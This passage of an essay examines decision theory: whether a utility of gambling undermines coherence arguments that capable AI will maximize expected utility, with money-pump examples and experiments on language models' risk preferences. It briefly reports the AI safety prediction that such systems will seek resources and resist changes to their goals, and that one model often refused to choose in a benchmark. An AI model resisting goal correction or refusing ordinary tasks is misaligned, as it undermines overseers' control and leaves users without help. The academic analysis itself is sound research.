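Mongin and Baccelli think it would be "utterly unpractical" to develop a theory of regret by assigning utilities to relabelled outcomes, and would rather change the expected utility formula. In a blog post, Schwarz instead suggests keeping the formula and constraining the utility function, and notes that Richard Pettigrew has rephrased one rival theory in this way.

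### Giving chances a value

Critch pointed to a different theory, which does not need sure outcomes. Richard Jeffrey developed it in the 1960s, and Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Its preferences are among propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. The agent has a degree of belief P and a desirability V for each proposition, and the desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability. If α and β cannot both be true,

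V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

Schwarz explains that "α or β" serves as a lottery between α and β. No lottery could have "the son gets the car without a toss" and "the daughter gets the car without a toss" as its prizes, but it makes sense to learn that one or the other is true.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, add propositions about chances, such as "the chance that I win $100 is one half". With these they can pinpoint the assumption that excludes a value for gambling. They call it Chance Neutrality: once it is given that something is true, it does not matter how likely it was. They also use David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in the event to that degree. Let L be the proposition that the outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ have chances p₁, …, pₙ. By Jeffrey's rule,

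V(L) = Σ P(Aᵢ given L) · V(Aᵢ and L).

The Principal Principle lets us replace P(Aᵢ given L) with pᵢ, and Chance Neutrality lets us replace V(Aᵢ and L) with V(Aᵢ). This gives Σ pᵢV(Aᵢ), von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. Someone who rejects Chance Neutrality still averages values, but she uses the value of winning $100 on a coin toss instead of the value of $100, so she never has to consider a sure $100 that she also gambled for.

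To argue against Chance Neutrality, Stefánsson and Bradley describe Ann, a mountain climber for whom confronting risk is part of what makes a climb worthwhile. They argue that she doesn't just want excitement, because she would not value an equally exciting simulation nearly as much. They also appeal to a theorem of Matthew Rabin's about someone with a concave utility curve who, however rich she is, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. If she instead dislikes the risk itself, she can refuse the first bet and accept the second if the possible gain is large enough. This is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires the standard formula, though rank-dependent utility can also explain her choices.

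Stefánsson and Bradley criticize Broome's redescriptions for satisfying Chance Neutrality only formally, by hiding chances in the descriptions of outcomes. Their own approach values chances explicitly, but it still risks triviality. If V(Aᵢ and L) can vary freely with L, we can again choose values to fit any ranking of lotteries. To make predictions, the theory needs assumptions about how people value chances. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, considers one such assumption, that chances of a good may have diminishing marginal utility, as money does.

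A drawback of Jeffrey's theory is that its utility function is less definite. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, only the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary. In Bolker's, as Mongin and Baccelli point out, the same preferences can fit different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose there are only two possibilities, one good and one bad, each with a probability of 0.5, and their desirabilities are 1 and −1. The same preferences may also fit probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2. We then cannot tell from preferences alone whether the agent sees an even chance of a moderate loss or a smaller chance of a larger one.

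The ambiguity disappears if desirability has no upper or lower limit, an assumption that Mongin and Baccelli find artificial. James Joyce removes the ambiguity by starting from comparisons of probability as well as preferences, but this abandons the traditional aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. When the agent knows the chances, as with a fair coin, the Principal Principle can rule out the second description, but only if we assume she obeys it.

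### Process utility

Harsanyi argued in 1993 that expected utility theory covers only "outcome-oriented attitudes". According to Le Menestrel, Harsanyi regarded the enjoyment of gambling as a process utility, which the theory must exclude for its utilities to measure the size of differences between outcomes. The economist who measured the flat-bonus agent's utility for $50 as 0.4 instead of 0.5 had failed to exclude her enjoyment of the process. But Harsanyi also saw a need for a formal theory that covers process utility.

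In Le Menestrel's model, an agent always chooses a pair consisting of a process and the consequence it leads to. A consequence is a probability distribution over outcomes, so it can be a lottery or a sure thing. The agent ranks processes and consequences separately, and only her ranking of consequences has to obey the expected utility axioms. Le Menestrel's optimality axiom connects the two rankings to her choices. If one pair's process and consequence are each at least as good as another's, she must find the whole pair at least as good. The simplest version has two processes, gambling and not gambling. A sure million reached by gambling is not an available pair, so nobody has to choose it.

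We can therefore infer a dislike of gambling from the Allais choices. The agent prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Since both are gambles, she must prefer the first when they are considered only as consequences. Now compare a sure $1 million with a gamble that offers an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Independence implies that she prefers this gamble as a consequence, yet she chooses the sure million. If she liked gambling at least as much as not gambling, the gamble would be at least as good in both respects, and she could not prefer the million.

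Some further choices would refute this reading. If we raised the sure $1 million to $2 million and she then switched to the same gamble, she would be turning down both a better consequence and a better process. In a second test, Le Menestrel replaces $1 million with $3 million throughout. If she then prefers the 11 per cent chance of $3 million to the 10 per cent chance of $5 million, the reading implies that she must also take a sure $3 million over the corresponding gamble. Violations of independence among gambles would undermine the reading too, because the inference about consequences depends on that axiom. But if she had taken the gamble in the original lower pair, we would have learned little, because she might like gambling or dislike it too weakly to change her choice.

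### What the mountaineer gives up

In 1950 Jacob Marschak described mountaineers who enjoy danger itself. Such a climber may prefer a 95 per cent chance of survival to both an 80 per cent chance and a 100 per cent chance. Marschak considered this irrational, because a better chance of survival should always be preferable. Le Menestrel disagrees. By consequences alone, the climber ranks certain survival first and the 80 per cent chance last. Both dangerous routes involve gambling, so she must take the safer of the two. She can choose either that route or the completely safe one, because the dangerous route has the better process but the worse consequence.

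With only two processes, however, the model excludes a climber who prefers a 95 per cent chance of survival to a 99 per cent chance. Ann may be like this, since she wants enough danger to require courage. We could allow for her by distinguishing slightly risky climbs from seriously risky ones. But if we treat every option as its own process, the model becomes trivial, because the ranking of processes can then copy the agent's choices and the optimality axiom holds automatically.

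The model allows dominated choices. Its ranking of consequences respects dominance, because it follows expected utility, but someone who dislikes gambling may still turn down the free chance of another $4 million. The model also does not limit how much she may give up to avoid gambling, because it ranks processes without measuring how much better one is than another. The same dislike could lead her to choose a sure $1 million over an even chance of $1 million or $1 billion.

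But a dominated choice is objectionable because the agent gives something up for nothing, and the mountaineer gets something in return. Stefánsson and Bradley say that Ann satisfies stochastic dominance once we count chances among the things she cares about. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley defends this rule: if two actions can lead only to the same good outcome or the same bad one, choose the action that makes the good one more likely. The rule would seem to rule out the mountaineer's climb if the two outcomes were survival and death, but Bradley divides outcomes according to their value to the agent, and for her it is better to survive a dangerous climb than a safe one.

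Whether she is making a mistake therefore depends on whether that difference is worth caring about, which the axioms do not determine. A climber might understandably care about it, but it is much harder to see why anyone should turn down a chance of $4 million, with no risk of losing money, just to avoid a gamble.

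## Does the objection weaken the case that capable AI will maximize expected utility?

Many AI safety researchers have predicted that sufficiently capable AI systems will act as expected utility maximizers, and that such systems will tend to seek resources and resist changes to their goals. They usually support the first prediction with a coherence argument: an agent whose preferences break the expected utility axioms will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards, and capable agents will avoid such losses, so they will come to obey the axioms. A utility of gambling threatens this argument if an agent that has one can break the axioms without losing anything it cares about.

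### Two pennies for a switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to popularize coherence arguments, illustrated them in a 2008 post, *The Allais Paradox*. The first choice is between $24,000 for sure and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second is between a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 and a 33 per cent chance of $27,000. The second choice amounts to a 34 per cent chance of facing the first, so independence requires the same preference in both. According to Yudkowsky, most people instead take the sure sum in the first choice and the $27,000 gamble in the second. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that the usual test for such patterns is biased against expected utility if people choose partly at random.

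Yudkowsky turns the pattern into a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends without a prize if the roll is above 34. Otherwise, a switch decides the prize at 12:05. At A, he pays the agent $24,000. At B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays the agent $27,000 unless it lands on 34. The switch starts at A, and before noon the agent pays a penny to move it to B. If the game continues, the agent pays another penny to move it back, because A now means $24,000 for certain.

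An agent with a taste for certainty behaves this way. Let u($27,000) = 1, u($24,000) = 0.95 and u($0) = 0, and add a bonus of 0.05 for a certain outcome. Before noon, B is worth 0.33 and A is worth 0.34 × 0.95 = 0.323. After noon, A is worth 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00 and B is worth 33/34, or about 0.971.

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why anyone would pay for B before noon, knowing that they would later pay to go back to A. An agent that looks ahead leaves the switch alone and keeps both pennies. But in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs pumps that work on agents with foresight. We can adapt one of them to Yudkowsky's game. The switch now starts at B, and before noon the agent may pay a small fee to lock it there. If it refuses and the game continues, it may move the switch to A for free. Because it foresees that it would do so, it values refusing at 0.323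 and locking the switch at 0.33 minus the fee. It therefore pays, although it could have had the same gamble for free by refusing and leaving the switch at B.

Gustafsson defends the other axioms in a similar way. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay at the start to keep A, because she foresees that refusing would leave her with B. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, even when one of them becomes slightly worse, can also end up paying for what she already had. His argument for continuity is only what he calls almost a money pump. It targets agents who would pay a fixed amount to remove a risk, however small. The agent with the certainty bonus does this, since it would give up nearly 0.05 of utility to turn a 99.9999 per cent chance of $24,000 into a certainty. Gustafsson finds this less clearly irrational than paying for something one could have kept for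 free, but still thinks it is irrational.

### Counting the certainty to come

When the agent valued A at 0.323 before noon, it ignored the bonus it knew it would receive later. Suppose the bonus is for the five minutes between noon and 12:05, when an agent with the switch at A already knows what it will get. If the agent includes that bonus in its calculation, it prefers A from the start.

| | Switch at A ($24,000) | Switch at B (33/34 chance of $27,000) |
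|---|---|---|
| Before noon, final odds only | 0.323 | 0.330 |
| Before noon, counting later certainty | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| After noon, if the game continues | 1.000 | 0.971 |

If the game ends at noon, the agent spends the five minutes certain of getting nothing. This adds 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.033 to both options before noon, so it cancels out.

This agent never pays to move the switch from A to B, and it has no reason to pay for a lock in the second game, because it is happy to end up at A. It avoids the pump without sticking to an old plan, and it satisfies Gustafsson's assumption that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. But it gives up the reduction of compound lotteries. To this agent, a 34 per cent chance of $24,000 in a single draw at 12:05 is worth 0.323, while the same chance in two stages is worth at least 0.34. It might pay something for the two-stage version,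 but it would get some time without suspense in return.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zut Allais!*, rejects a utility of certainty. He argues in the comments that the step from 33 to 34 per cent must matter as much as the step from 99 per cent to certainty. Otherwise, news about a die roll changes how large the steps seem to an agent, and its preferences switch. This is a good objection to an agent that looks only at the final odds and gives certainty a bonus. But an agent that counts the certainty it could have later prefers A both before and after the first roll.

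### What belongs in an outcome?

Gustafsson can reply that the agent doesn't break the axioms. He defines a final outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about, so $24,000 after a calm wait and $24,000 after a nervous one are different outcomes. The agent's preferences over these outcomes satisfy independence. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) similarly reconciles the Allais choices with independence by including in each outcome what people would have won by choosing differently.

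To stop people from escaping every pump in this way, Gustafsson, much like Broome, treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He then argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped or about sticking to an earlier plan, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This argument doesn't apply to suspense, because the five minutes the agent cares about are still to come. Gustafsson would need a separate reason why suspense should not matter. Critch also denied that it is rational to value uncertainty for itself, but he did not give such a reason.

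The coherence argument therefore has a problem whichever way outcomes are defined. If outcomes are only prizes, the agent violates the axioms without losing anything it values. If they include the process, the agent maximizes expected utility, but we may still be able to predict very little about what it will do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has made the second point more generally. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. For example, a robot that just twitches on the ground could be maximizing expected utility.

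Shah's point is less damaging if we know something about what the agent values, as in Schwarz's chess example. An agent that values money and dislikes suspense will still take steps to get more money.

### Theorem or pressure?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximizer or be liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but does not mention losses. Dutch book theorems, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley adds that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions that may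 be false.

Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg might not help. Thornley argues that such an agent can avoid every money pump against incomplete preferences by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. Gustafsson considers a similar policy and replies that, once the earlier option is gone, departing from the policy is not irrational. He may be right, but a forecast about AI depends on whether systems might follow the policy, even if rationality doesn't require them to.

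One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem that an agent's preferences are not circular if no series of switches between possible worlds can return it to where it started after a net payment. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The critic also thought Thornley expected too much of informal summaries, which rarely list every assumption. They eventually agreed on most of the substance, including that coherence alone cannot show that AI will be dangerous, because one also has to explain why it would have goals.

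The utility of gambling raises a separate difficulty. The agent in Yudkowsky's game can rank everything, and Gustafsson's argument for the weakest form of independence does not assume completeness. Thornley's policy therefore doesn't help an agent that looks only at final odds. It is also unnecessary for an agent that takes its later certainty into account.

AI Impacts takes a more moderate view in a page written mainly by Katja Grace. Coherence arguments show that agents with preferences are under some pressure to become more coherent, but the pressure may be too weak to matter. For an agent to make itself more coherent, it must be able to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, want to avoid the loss, and be able to change its own preferences. If it does change them, the result will probably resemble the original agent with fewer internal conflicts. An agent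 that trades red balls for blue ones at inconsistent rates is more likely to settle on a single rate than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively.

The losses from incoherence can be small. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes bets that exploited inconsistencies in a language model's forecasts about shares, with an average profit of about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked. However, those inconsistencies were in its probabilities, not its attitude to risk. Some effective systems also violate independence. The LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives the example of an economy. People who expect an event spend money preparing for it, and so have less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes the preferences that guide the economy when the event doesn't happen, yet economies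 become more powerful over time.

An agent that gives something up for calm or excitement, and gets it, has no inconsistency to correct and so no internal reason to change. Its developers might still want to change it. A company that wants a trading system to make money will see the money the system gives up for calm as wasted, and may train the preference away. The company would do so because its goals differ from the system's, not because the system is incoherent.

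### When nothing is certain

We can infer the best reply to the objection from the two-function model of Diecidue and colleagues. In that model, an agent departs from expected utility only when it compares a gamble with a sure thing, and real options are almost never sure things, because banks can fail and machines can break down. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Yudkowsky's prize will not be paid, whatever the switch setting. After noon, A is then a gamble worth 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.941, and B is worth about 0.961. The agent wants B both before and after the first roll, as expected utility theory recommends.

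High stakes weaken the effect even if sure things exist. If every prize is a hundred times as valuable but the bonus stays at 0.05, the sure sum is worth 95.05 and the gamble about 97.06. Conlisk's small bonus for gambling disappears in the same way. The decisions that most worry AI safety researchers have very high stakes and uncertain results, so a fixed bonus for certainty would hardly affect them. Yudkowsky made a moral point about the stakes by replacing the dollars with lives, which makes it uncomfortable to defend a worse option for the sake of a state of mind.

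The reply depends on what counts as certain. If an agent treats a 99 per cent chance as a sure thing, it will often find such chances, and its bonus for certainty will again affect ordinary decisions. The bonus might also grow with the stakes. One of Yudkowsky's readers noted that if people made the Allais choices however large the prizes became, the value of certainty would have to grow without limit.

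A taste for risk that depends on the amount of risk does not disappear either. With the earlier bonus of 0.4ap(1 − p) for a chance p of a prize worth a, a half chance of the prize is worth 0.6a, and a 99 per cent chance of a prize worth 0.55a is worth about 0.547a. The agent therefore takes the half chance, though that option has the lower expected utility (0.5a against about 0.545a). Neither option is certain, and multiplying the stakes does not change the choice. Ann the mountaineer, who values confronting danger, may have a preference of this kind. If an AI system had one, an expected utility model that ignored it would wrongly predict important decisions as well as trivial ones.

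### Experiments on language models

Researchers have begun to look for these patterns in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes. They used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, and did the same for lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

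This is evidence for expected utility, but a limited test for a utility of gambling. A love of gambling would make a model consistently value lotteries above their expected utility, and a dislike would make it value them below. The researchers report the average size of this gap, which does not show whether the model likes or dislikes gambling. Also, their utility scale comes from how reliably a model prefers one option to another, not from its choices among gambles. A model could obey all the axioms with a utility function curved differently from that scale, and still show a gap. A small gap is therefore better evidence for expected utility than a large one would be against it.

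Later studies disagree about how coherent the preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices across seven models, but it also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every combination of model and dataset showed more intransitivity than random noise around a single ranking could explain. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied the options by degrees and found less coherence than Mazeika and colleagues had. It also found that reasoning mattered more to coherence than model size did.

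*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms, including independence, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. It also offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, many choices between a sure sum and a gamble. The model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. The paper's equation for these choices included a constant that could favour or oppose gambling regardless of the payouts, in effect a flat utility of gambling. The sharp switch where the average payout matched the sure sum suggests that this constant was close to zero.

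However, the researchers could create an aversion to gambling. When they prompted the model to feel mild fear, it never gambled. When they added a pattern associated with fear to its internal activations, it accepted bets with a possible loss only in return for something like an entry fee. This looks more like a dislike of gambling than a curved utility function, but because the researchers induced it, it doesn't show what the model prefers by default.

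Language models that lose money at a slot machine may be chasing losses rather than enjoying the gamble. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six mostly small or older models $100 to play a machine on which they lost an average of 10 per cent of each bet. With fixed $10 bets, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 per cent of games, depending on the model. When they chose their own bets, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 per cent. In a follow-up experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose one stake and had to keep it, but in 85 per cent when it could choose again each round. A steady taste for risk should not depend so heavily on being able to revise the bet, and Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to loss chasing.

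Their second task comes closer to testing this directly, because the most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss. Models normally preferred the least variable one. Asking them to set their own goals raised the share choosing the most variable gamble from 26–32 per cent to 38–42 per cent. But a player who needs to reach a target has a good reason to take bigger risks, even if it doesn't value risk itself.

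Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing between investments described by their average return and variability. The models almost always rejected plainly worse investments, but adding an irrelevant third option could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. This violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the independence axiom. A model might avoid variability because it has a concave utility curve or because it dislikes risk itself, and we cannot infer which from its risk aversion alone.

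The newest evidence points towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and a sure 7.57 tokens. The figure was 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfectly risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and its indifference point shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or separately. Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

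Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more consistent because they increasingly calculate expected value and choose the option with the higher one. This fits what the coherence argument predicts, but a model can learn to do this in training without ever losing anything to a money pump. The exceptions suggest that greater capability does not guarantee greater consistency. Risk aversion alone would not count against the coherence argument, because expected utility theory allows it. An indifference point that shifts when the same offers are presented differently is harder to reconcile with the theory.

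Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate attitudes to risk from the diminishing value of extra tokens, and that even-odds lotteries may not predict behaviour in real tasks. When a model values a gamble at its average payout, the simplest explanation is that it has neither a curved utility function nor any liking or dislike of risk itself. When it values the gamble at less, the cause could be a curved utility function or a dislike of risk. To tell these apart, experimenters could estimate a model's utilities from choices between gambles, then test whether those utilities predict its choices between gambles and sure things. They could also offer the same final odds in one draw and in two, with a wait between the draws. A model that consistently gave up some of its payout to get one version, however the choice was worded, would be showing a preference about the risk itself.
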